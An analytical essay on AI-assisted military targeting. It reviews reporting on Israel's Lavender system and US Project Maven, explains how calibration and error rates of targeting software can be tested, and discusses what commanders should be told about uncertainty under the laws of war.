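Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post for a December 2024 investigation that Lavender did score people on how likely they were to be militants, which contradicts the denial. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system for finding military sites, took between three minutes and five hours, so not every review lasted only 20 seconds. At the start of the war, the army cut the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and one soldier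 said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with none. Another source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

The Post's findings suggest that the amount of checking varied widely and sometimes fell to almost none. They don't justify the footnote in which Kahn and colleagues cite the Post and call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Both investigations relied on anonymous insiders, so outsiders can't rule out that some of the same people spoke to both outlets.

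The Post also found that reports to senior commanders didn't distinguish algorithmic findings from those of human sources, although an analyst could click through to the underlying information. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. By this account, the commanders reviewing these reports saw only the fused result.

An analysis discussed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army's AI tools have done more for speed than for accuracy. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that approving thousands of strikes individually made mass bombardment appear legal.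 On his view, even perfect human review of each strike would not have solved the main problem.

Much of the harm Abraham describes would have happened even if every target had been correctly identified. Two officers said the army would accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, who was often at home with his family.

### The case for AI cross-checks

People misidentify targets without AI too, as they did in Kabul. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reviews thousands of incidents in several wars to find problems that AI might help with. In one incident, a pilot mistakenly linked information about a threat to a location occupied by civilians and friendly forces, and attacked it. Software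 that compared the pilot's target with known civilian and friendly positions could have raised an alarm.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool of this kind that Palantir has demonstrated, the Collateral Concern Check. It searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a proposed target. The tool always checks the no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so Palantir's engineers suggest that users add phone locations, recent photographs from social media, and reports from aid workers and journalists. Much of this material is in documents and videos that staff would not have time to review.

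In the district example, suppose such a check caught 70 per cent of the 950 civilian buildings and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the military ones. If the better human reviewer then examined the rest using different evidence, about 25 civilian and 271 military buildings would remain on the list. Civilian buildings would make up 9 per cent of the list, compared with 23 per cent with the human reviewer alone. The check would remove far fewer errors if the reviewer relied on the same sources, or if the users had connected only an incomplete no-strike list.

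Greater accuracy can also encourage an army to attack more often. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. By the same arithmetic, 100 strikes with a 10 per cent error rate produce 10 false identifications, and 300 strikes at 5 per cent produce 15. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly argues that better accuracy alone will not reduce civilian harm, because faster targeting also leaves less time to verify each target.

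The disagreement is largely about what armies will do with the time they save. In 2015 planners told David Deptula, a retired American general, that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Faster searches could shorten that without reducing the checking. But Deptula, who welcomes such tools, does not expect to use them in a war with China, where there might be thousands of targets a day. A Pentagon official told the magazine that speed itself greatly increases the risk to civilians. Crootof answers that the design of the whole decision process matters more than whether it includes AI, and the Pentagon has closed offices that worked on that design.

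There is little evidence from actual strikes, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that early Maven software reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. It also describes a 2019 strike in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home.

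The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly treated it as a threat. Shabibi's comparison for Somalia can't isolate the software's effect, because the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified.

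## Testing whether stated confidence matches the error rate

In the imaginary district, the software gave each of 1,250 buildings a 98.6 per cent chance of being military. An army that checked a random sample would soon find that only about a quarter were military. Most ways of measuring calibration compare stated confidence with actual results in this way.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

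Suppose testers run the software on 1,000 buildings whose function they already know, with these results:

| Stated chance of being military | Buildings | Actually military | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 50% | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated chance along the bottom and the observed share up the side. Perfectly calibrated software would produce points on the diagonal. Here the points for 50 and 90 per cent fall below it, so the software is overconfident.

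The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated chance and observed share, weighted by the number of buildings in each group. In this example it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 7 percentage points.

The ECE depends on how testers group the results. Suppose a system gives some buildings a 60 per cent chance of being military and an equal number an 80 per cent chance, but 80 per cent of the first set and 60 per cent of the second are military. If testers group the two sets separately, the ECE is 20 percentage points. If they combine them, the ECE is zero, because the average stated chance and the observed share are both 70 per cent. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of calibration methods, reports that researchers still disagree about how to measure calibration, partly for this reason.

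Useless software can also have a perfect ECE. In the example, 310 of the 1,000 buildings are military, so a program that gave every building a 31 per cent chance of being military would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing any building from another. The Brier score penalises this failure to distinguish. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for military, 0 for civilian), so lower is better. The software in the table scores 0.170, and the program that always answers 31 per cent scores 0.214. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses the Brier score as a main measure and the ECE as a secondary one to avoid rewarding such a program.

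Brier scores are comparable only when they are calculated on the same buildings. Where only 1 building in 20 is military, answering 5 per cent every time scores 0.048, which looks much better than 0.170. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between degrees of extreme overconfidence. A civilian building given a 98.6 per cent chance of being military adds 0.97 to the total before averaging, and one given 99.99 per cent adds 1.00. Under log loss, another measure, the penalties are 4.3 and 9.2.

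These averages can hide a group of sites on which the software does very badly. Suppose the software identifies 1,000 sites as military with 90 per cent confidence, and 900 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated overall. But 50 of the sites are beside military bases, on land that may once have belonged to them, and only 20 of those 50 are military. The other 30 are schools, clinics and homes. The software is correct for 40 per cent of the sites beside bases, compared with 93 per cent of the remaining sites.

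Testers would find this only if they scored sites near bases separately. Even then, 20 correct out of 50 is consistent with a true accuracy rate of about 26 to 55 per cent, so they would need to test far more of these sites than a random sample contains.

### Consistency tests for tracking software

Tracking software reports its confidence as a variance instead of a probability. Engineers test it by dividing the squared error by the predicted variance. The result should average 1 for a single quantity, such as a position along a road, and the number of quantities when there are several.

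There are two versions of the test. The *normalised estimation error squared* (NEES) uses the difference between the estimate and the true position, so testers must know the truth. The *normalised innovation squared* (NIS) uses the difference between each new sensor report and the software's prediction of it, so an army could calculate it during a war. In matrix form, with *e* for the estimation error, *P* for its stated covariance, *y* for the difference between report and prediction, and *S* for the covariance expected for that difference:

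NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e

NIS = yᵀS⁻¹y

The NIS can't detect a consistent misassociation. In the earlier example of 25 reports about the building next door, the estimate was 40 metres off and the stated uncertainty was 2 metres, so the NEES is about (40/2)², or 400, when it should be 1. But the next report will also be about the building next door and will differ from the prediction by about the expected amount, so the NIS will average 1, just as it would if the reports were about the right building.

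In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) found a similar disagreement in a simulated system that tracks drones using mobile-phone signals. The NIS averaged 0.55 where 3 was correct, which suggested the tracker was too cautious, but the NEES averaged 23.29 where 4 was correct, so the tracker was badly overconfident. One cause was a consistent error of about 8 metres in its range measurements. Because the measurements varied by only 2.3 metres, they agreed with each other, and the tracker became increasingly confident in a wrong position. Gurung and colleagues advise against using the stated uncertainty of such a tracker in gating or fusion.

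A single run is not enough for either test. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) recommends averaging the NEES over many simulated runs and comparing it with 95 per cent limits. For a sound tracker estimating four quantities, those limits are 0.5 and 11.1 at one moment of a single run, but 3.3 and 4.8 when the NEES is averaged over 50 runs.

Both tests can also miss errors that cancel, as when a tracker is overconfident about a target's east-west position and too cautious about its north-south position. A tracker that follows a civilian van perfectly will pass both tests, because neither checks what the van is.

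### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of possible answers instead of a single probability, and guarantees how often the list will include the right answer. It works with any software that scores the possible answers, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose testers have 99 buildings of known function that the software did not train on. For each building, they subtract the software's probability for the true function from 1, then rank the results from smallest to largest. If the 90th result is 0.7, the list for any new building will contain every function that the software gives at least a 30 per cent chance. A building scored as 60 per cent command post, 35 per cent school and 5 per cent warehouse gets the list "command post or school".

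The guarantee holds if the new building is drawn in the same way as the other 99. Its shortfall is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it is among the 90 smallest, which means the list includes the true function.

This guarantee holds on average across all lists, so it has the same limitation as the ECE. A list with one entry may also be right less than 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the only possible functions are military and civilian, and half of 1,000 lists contain both. Those 500 are always right, so the other 500 need to be right only 400 times, or 80 per cent, for the total to reach 900.

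The larger problem is that the new building must be sampled in the same way as the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistical properties. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) describes it as hard to verify and often violated in practice. A new war almost certainly violates it, because the buildings, the weather, the enemy's habits and the language of the posts may all differ from those in the test data.

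*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a sudden change to measure how badly the guarantee can fail. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, used records from February to July to set the lists of possible answers to include the right one 90 per cent of the time, and tested them on later records. The share of lists that included the right answer ranged from 12 to 100 per cent across the tasks. It fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

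Standard tests for detecting a change in the data flagged all eight tasks, so they did not help predict which would fail. The three worst failures were in models that took roughly half of their predictive power from a single feature. Heavy reliance on one feature is only a rough warning sign, because a model that took 43 per cent of its power that way was barely affected. It would still be a reason to examine a targeting system closely if it depends mainly on, say, phone locations.

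*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tests one method for handling a change in conditions. On standard image collections, the method recovered some of the lost reliability by making the lists of possible labels longer. In targeting, more buildings would be labelled "command post or school".

### Calibration under cloud and other changes

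Ordinary confidence scores also become less reliable when conditions change. The most relevant evidence is *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 image models, half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures. The researchers added a simple classifier to each model to sort overhead images by scene or land use, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur to the images.

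On clear images, the models were right 84 per cent of the time on average, with an ECE of about 0.04. At the third of five cloud levels, accuracy fell to 34 per cent, the ECE was above 0.2 for all but one model, and nearly all the models became overconfident. Their calibration ranking on clear images barely predicted their ranking under cloud, so a buyer could not have used the clear-image results to choose the model that was best calibrated under cloud.

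*Temperature scaling*, the usual correction, barely helped. It uses one number, fitted on cases with known answers, to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Lehmann and colleagues fitted it on clear images, much as an army would have to fit it on past data before a war. Under moderate cloud, the average ECE of the satellite-trained models was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it. A different type of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

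Sending the least confident tenth of the answers to a person helped on clear images, but the benefit shrank to zero as the cloud thickened, because many wrong answers had high confidence.

The cloud was synthetic, the categories were not military, and the researchers did not retrain the underlying models, though retraining might have changed the results. But other studies had similar results. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections fitted after training helped under mild changes in the data but could make calibration worse than no correction under severe ones. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit-recognition model had an ECE of 1.5 per cent on images like those in its training data and 16 per cent on a different set of digit images.

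Developers rarely check. Lehmann and colleagues looked through 152 papers on satellite-image models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

### How many verified identifications a test needs

Suppose testers check 300 of the software's military identifications, chosen at random, and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. For any test that finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

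A test with no errors in 300 cases can't rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about 10 false identifications on a day with 1,000 targets.

| Verified identifications, none wrong | Highest error rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) | False identifications per 1,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 181 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

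A single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent, or 16 of the day's 1,000 targets. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one false identification that day.

The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are independent. If they came from 30 bases, and the judgements about the ten buildings at each base were always right or wrong together because they relied on one shared record, the test would effectively contain 30 cases and the limit would be about 10 per cent. The limit also applies only to the whole mixture of sites. If 15 of the 300 were near schools, the first row of the table gives the limit for that group.

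The checkers also have to be good at catching false identifications. If they notice only half of them, finding none in 300 limits the true rate to 2 per cent, not 1. Checkers who work from the same target database as the software might notice hardly any.

### Why war produces so little ground truth

A campaign may involve thousands of targeting judgments, but the army rarely learns which were correct. Investigators mostly examine sites that the army has struck, and usually only those where somebody has reported civilian harm. They learn little about candidates that analysts rejected, and a strike on an empty civilian warehouse may never lead to an inquiry.

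A recorded error rate can therefore be far too low. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 strikes, 50 hit falsely identified sites. Civilians are hurt in 20 of those 50, outsiders report 15 of the 20, and the military accepts 5 of the reports. The official error rate is then 0.5 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. Counts of civilian harm can also overstate the error rate, because they include people hurt near correctly identified targets.

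The force that carried out a strike is often the one that examines it. Internal US Africa Command documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) showed that in the first half of 2019 the command had tracked seven reports of attacks in Somalia that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties there for all of 2019, and only two for more than a decade of operations. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers a longer period and relies on local reports, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths.

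Official reviews sometimes acknowledge large numbers of civilian deaths. The Pentagon's review of its 2025 campaign in Yemen acknowledged more than 140 in two strikes, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, and it has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

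### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Measuring an AI system's error rate also requires knowing which strikes it contributed to. The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, suggests that the US military may not always know this.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed al-Rawi, who was standing a few metres away. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for that night's strikes. The military eventually accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence dated January 2025.

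Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Independent, quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

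The two statements are compatible only if the first means very little, because an investigation that never looked for AI use, or had no records of it, would also find no indication of it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and writes that these assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) quotes Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, who concludes that the military cannot trace where the intelligence behind the strike came from. She may be right, but the spokesperson could also have lacked access to records held elsewhere.

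Nobody has shown that this was a false identification. Central Command told The Independent that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting, and the published accounts do not establish whose car it was. If the car belonged to a militia, al-Rawi was a civilian killed near a correctly identified target. The case is much better evidence about record-keeping than about Maven's accuracy.

### Early Maven use in Somalia

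Without records of individual strikes, outsiders can only compare periods. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, did this for Somalia, using Airwars' database of alleged American strikes since 2007 to compare the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

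| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 deaths come from a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes with casualties also rose, from about 9 of 64 to 31 or more of 153, but this increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

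Any of several other changes at about the same time could have increased civilian deaths without Maven. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. The US also used private contractors more. Since the looser rules began before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes strikes under both the old rules and the new ones.

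Some of the increase could also be an increase in reporting. According to Airwars, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and a later team may have searched more thoroughly.

Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but does not claim that it caused the deaths. The finding is sound, but the figures cannot show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because nobody knows how many civilians the same strikes would have killed without it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny reports no figures from the company to support this.

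### A test on sites of known function

An army could avoid most of these problems by testing the whole process, software and reviewers together, in places where it can verify the results, such as bases at home or in allied countries and the towns around them. Inspectors would visit each building or confirm its function from records that the targeting system does not use.

The testers would then build a file on each building from real images, posts and database entries, and plant three kinds of fault:

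- *Copies*: three reworded versions of a post already in the file, from different accounts.
- *Neighbours*: genuine evidence about a nearby military building, attached to a civilian one.
- *Outdated records*: an old entry listing a building as military when it is now a school or a clinic.

One fault can hide the effect of fixing another, so the testers need all eight combinations of the three faults, from none to all three. Randomly assigning 300 civilian buildings to each combination would produce 2,400 civilian files. Another 600 files on military buildings would keep reviewers from scoring well by rejecting everything. At 20 minutes a file, 25 analysts could review all 3,000 in a week.

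The trial has to be blind. Neither the analysts nor the software's developers should know which buildings are military or which files contain planted faults, and a separate team should hold the answers until every probability and decision is on record. Analysts who expect traps will look harder than usual, so they should receive the files as part of a routine exercise with realistic deadlines. The exercise should run on a copy of the system that has no connection to real strike lists.

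Testers add the planted copies without regard to a building's function, so the copies carry no information and should not change the stated probability. Unlike the exact-answer experiments on language models, this check does not require testers to calculate the correct probability. For planted neighbours and outdated records, the main result is the share of civilian buildings that analysts approve as targets. If analysts approve none of the 300 in one version, the error rate for that kind of file is probably below 1 per cent. If they approve 15, it is about 5 per cent, with a likely range of roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

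If the testers gave some files at random to teams without the AI, the results would show whether the AI reduces false identifications, a comparison that was impossible in Somalia. The testers should also report calibration separately for schools, clinics and other sites near bases. Because a fifth of the buildings in the trial are military, they should adjust the overall figures to a realistic base rate.

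A trial at home can't reproduce an enemy who hides and deceives. Testers can get some idea of how the software would perform in a new war by setting aside one region or season at a time, adjusting the software on the others and testing it on the one they set aside. A large drop in performance would be a warning, but a small one would not guarantee that the software is safe to use in conditions unlike any of those tested.

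The army would need to keep testing after a war began. It could log the software's version, its score and the evidence for every nomination, and send a random sample, including rejected sites, to people who had not seen the files and would gather new evidence. At 30 checks a day, it would need ten days to complete 300, and a campaign hitting 1,000 targets a day would have hit 10,000 by then. The army would therefore have to run the trial on known sites before the campaign.

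## What a decision-maker must be told about uncertainty

An army that tested its targeting process on sites of known function would still have to report the results to the officers who approve strikes. The legal duties of those officers partly determine what they need to know.

### The duty to verify a target

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If there is doubt about whether a school, a house or a place of worship is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume that it is not, and a similar rule covers people. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, describes the duty to verify as binding custom, which applies even to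 countries that have not joined.

It is less clear how much doubt is acceptable. Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, quotes two documents on this from the International Committee of the Red Cross (*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss, 2025). The 1987 commentary on the treaty requires commanders to call for more information "even if there is only slight doubt". The 2009 guidance requires as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which is less than a criminal court would need. Together, these mean that slight doubt obliges a commander to look further but does not necessarily rule out an attack.

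American commanders usually record that they are "reasonably certain" a target is military. According to the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, there was no legal presumption of civilian status. Since the manual was revised in July 2023, commanders have had to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) doubts that the revision raised the amount of evidence a commander needs, because speculation was not enough under the old edition either.

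Under the Manual, how certain a commander must be depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the military advantage. The Manual contains no guidance on how to weigh these factors. Its examples of feasible precautions include reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, which is directly relevant to old records.

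The presumption appears to be still in force, since Just Security cited that section of the Manual as current after the Minab strike. But the number of people helping commanders to protect civilians fell in 2025. Early that year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders how far to cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, according to a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine chose the smallest cut on offer and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The programme still shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen by the start of the war with Iran.

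Central Command had an interest in keeping its staff, but it made this prediction about a year before Minab, without the benefit of hindsight. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. The Pentagon's inspector general has since found that the department is violating its own civilian-harm policy and federal law, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations*.

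### Honest error and failure to check

Commanders can't inspect every site, so lawyers judge them on the information available at the time. In a 2019 American strike at Baghuz, Syria, the ground commander relied on assurances from a partner force, reports from American troops and drone video, none of which revealed any civilians. The strike killed between 4 and 64 civilians, depending on the source. Voss writes that a four-star general later concluded that the commander had used inaccurate data "through no fault of his own". Baghuz involved undetected civilians rather than a false identification, but someone who relied on an outdated record could make the same defence.

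Just Security argues that the defence is much weaker for Minab, where the school was a fixed building and its civilian use was visible in unclassified satellite images. It concludes that the failure to keep the intelligence current broke the duty to take precautions, whether or not the attack on a civilian building was itself a violation.

Both arguments could be right about different people. An officer who received the coordinates on the eve of the war may have been reasonable to trust them, while the military as a whole had years to check the site and did not. The unpublished findings would help show which officers had reason to doubt the record. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about the age of their intelligence. Those alerts did not identify the building as a school, but they make it harder to call reliance on the record reasonable.

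*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) points out that a violation of the laws of war is not always a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove that someone intended to attack a civilian site. According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge, because negligence can be enough for a conviction.

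*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that several international courts have treated recklessness as criminal intent. Hathaway and Khan examined the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that many of the errors came from systemic failures. Hathaway, who wrote the reform proposals without Khan, argues that states should have to correct systems that keep producing the same mistakes, because prosecuting individuals won't fix those systems.

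An officer's knowledge affects all of these judgements. An officer who sees only "98.6 per cent" beside the imaginary warehouse can honestly and perhaps reasonably approve the strike, but not after learning that the figure comes from one seven-year-old post. Staff who leave the doubts out of a report therefore make a bad decision more likely and easier to defend.

### Should "reasonable certainty" have a number?

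Recording confidence as a number makes it possible to check later whether that confidence was justified. Suppose inspectors check 200 approved targets and find that 30 were civilian. If the officers had recorded only that they were reasonably certain, nobody could say whether 30 mistakes were more than they had been prepared to accept. If they had recorded 95 per cent for each target, they would have expected about 10 to be civilian, and 30 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

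Military lawyers also have trouble advising on a standard that has no stated threshold for certainty. In *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a series of posts on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at West Point, a former legal adviser objects to telling a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The adviser criticizes the presumption but doesn't call for a percentage. Voss reports a related worry from the law professor Geoff Corn that commanders could read the Manual as giving them so much discretion that the presumption has no effect.

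However, Voss argues in the same article that nobody can set the level in advance, because what is reasonable depends on the situation. Voss also argues that commanders weigh the risks by experience instead of by calculation. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) also rejects a fixed threshold, arguing that it does not reflect how targeting works in practice.

Some simple arithmetic supports them. Let *H* be how bad it would be to strike a civilian building and *B* how bad it would be to leave a real military one alone. If *p* is the probability that the building is military, a strike does less expected harm than holding back only when:

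p > H / (H + B)

If striking a civilian building would be 19 times worse than sparing a military one, the threshold for striking is a 95 per cent probability that the building is military. Sparing a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city could be far more harmful, and if that lowered the ratio to 4 to 1, the threshold would fall to 80 per cent. One percentage for every attack would therefore be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. A commander who refuses to name a threshold still applies one when deciding whether to strike. The formula leaves out the duty to verify, which comes first.

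Suppose software gives a building a 95 per cent chance of being military, but nobody has tested the software in that region. In its original tests, half the buildings were military, so 95 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. If 1 building in 20 is military in the new region and the software works just as well there, the true probability is 50 per cent. If false alarms are also nearly five times as common, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability to 17 per cent.

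A rule requiring 90 per cent would let this target through because of a number that had no support in that region. A rule with no number might not stop it either, because an officer impressed by the score could write "reasonably certain". An inspector would then have no figure to compare with the results later.

Critics of a threshold are right that passing one should not count as verification. Auditing is still a good reason to record a probability for every target, along with evidence that the source of that probability can be trusted. No such evidence exists for an untested system, so the officer would have to rely on the base rate and on checks that do not depend on the software.

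### Probability and confidence in its basis

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgement. A probability of 80 per cent can have a strong basis or a very weak one.

Suppose one detector has been right on 240 of 300 verified buildings in a district, and another on 4 of 5. Both have a success rate of 80 per cent, but the first record is consistent with a true rate of about 75 to 84 per cent, and the second with anything from 28 to more than 99 per cent. An officer told only "80 per cent" for each would not know that a few more checks could change the second estimate a lot.

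Analysts sometimes confuse likelihood with confidence, according to Voss. An analyst who tells a commander "with high confidence" that a target is military may mean that it is very probably military, or that good evidence shows it is only slightly more likely than not to be military.

Words for probability cause a similar problem. Under ICD 203, "likely" and "probable" can describe something with a 55 per cent chance, and "unlikely" something with a 45 per cent chance. Voss thinks these ranges may surprise some decision-makers. If 100 buildings each had a 55 per cent chance of being military, every one could be called "likely" military, yet about 45 would be civilian. People can also attach different probabilities to the same word, just as the army officers in Samet's study interpreted the same source grades differently. Printing the percentage beside the word would remove most of this ambiguity.

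Officers who run operations also use different terms from the intelligence staff who advise them. "Reasonably certain" comes from the operational and legal side and has no set place on the ICD 203 scale. The Pentagon recognised the mismatch in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm and called for standard terms. It is unclear whether that work survived later cuts.

A written standard also does not guarantee good practice. Congress has required intelligence agencies to train their staff in ICD 203 every year for five years, and Voss presumes this is because analysts were not applying it well enough.

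### How a hedge disappears

A careful estimate can reach the commander without its uncertainty, even if nobody intends to mislead. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which Voss summarises, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer describes a habit he calls the "best guess" strategy. People find it hard to reason with several uncertain facts at once, so they tend to accept or reject a doubtful piece of evidence completely.

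Suppose one analyst is 80 per cent sure that a photograph shows the warehouse. A second accepts this as settled and is 80 per cent sure that the crates in the picture contain ammunition. A third accepts both conclusions and is 80 per cent sure that the army still uses the building. The commander receives the third analyst's figure of 80 per cent, but the chance that all three conclusions are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent.

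Testing each analyst's calibration would not reveal this error, because it arose in the handovers between analysts. Software that summarises reports can make the same error by changing "possibly the old warehouse" to "the old warehouse".

Qualifications can easily be lost. In the case of the quarry at Thaqban, the analyst's private label of "possible" never appeared in her public thread. Commanders reading the Israeli reports described by The Washington Post could not tell which findings came from an algorithm and which came from human sources. Asking people to be more careful with words is unlikely to be enough. A safer system would attach the original probability to each claim and prevent anyone from passing on the claim without it.

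### What the report should contain

A report on a proposed target should begin with a single probability that the target is military and a short statement of how well founded that figure is. Six more entries would show the commander the main ways the figure could be wrong. The table gives these entries for the warehouse, with some invented details.

| Entry | What it might contain for the warehouse | Error it exposes |
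|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | One: a post that three other accounts copied | Double counting |
| Other objects the evidence could concern | Two other old warehouses and a military building next door | Misassociation |
| Last observation of military use | Seven years ago | Outdated record |
| Evidence against | A furniture company listed at the address last year | One-sided search |
| Tested error rate for this kind of site | 12 of 40 verified identifications near bases were wrong | Overconfident score |
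| Not checked | Recent satellite images; the building's owner | Silence mistaken for confirmation |

The entry should give the number of origins before the number of reports, or instead of it. An officer who sees four reports will find it hard to ignore three of them, even after learning that they are copies. Where the number of origins is uncertain, the entry could give a range, such as "one to three".

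The second entry is useful only if analysts have looked for other candidates. In Kabul, it could have read "any of thousands of other white Corollas", and the commander might then have asked what distinguished this one. The entry should also allow for the right object not being among the candidates.

Decision-makers should be given the date when military use was last observed. The date of the file, or of its latest review, could make old evidence look new. If analysts have a newer image, they should say whether it shows any military activity, because a picture of a closed door is only weak evidence that the military use continues.

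Evidence against the identification will often be missing because nobody looked for it. Commanders set priorities for what intelligence staff collect, and Voss notes that these rarely include civilian objects. Staff can therefore collect many signs of military use without ever looking for a school timetable or a shop's opening hours. When they report that they found no evidence against the identification, they should always describe the search.

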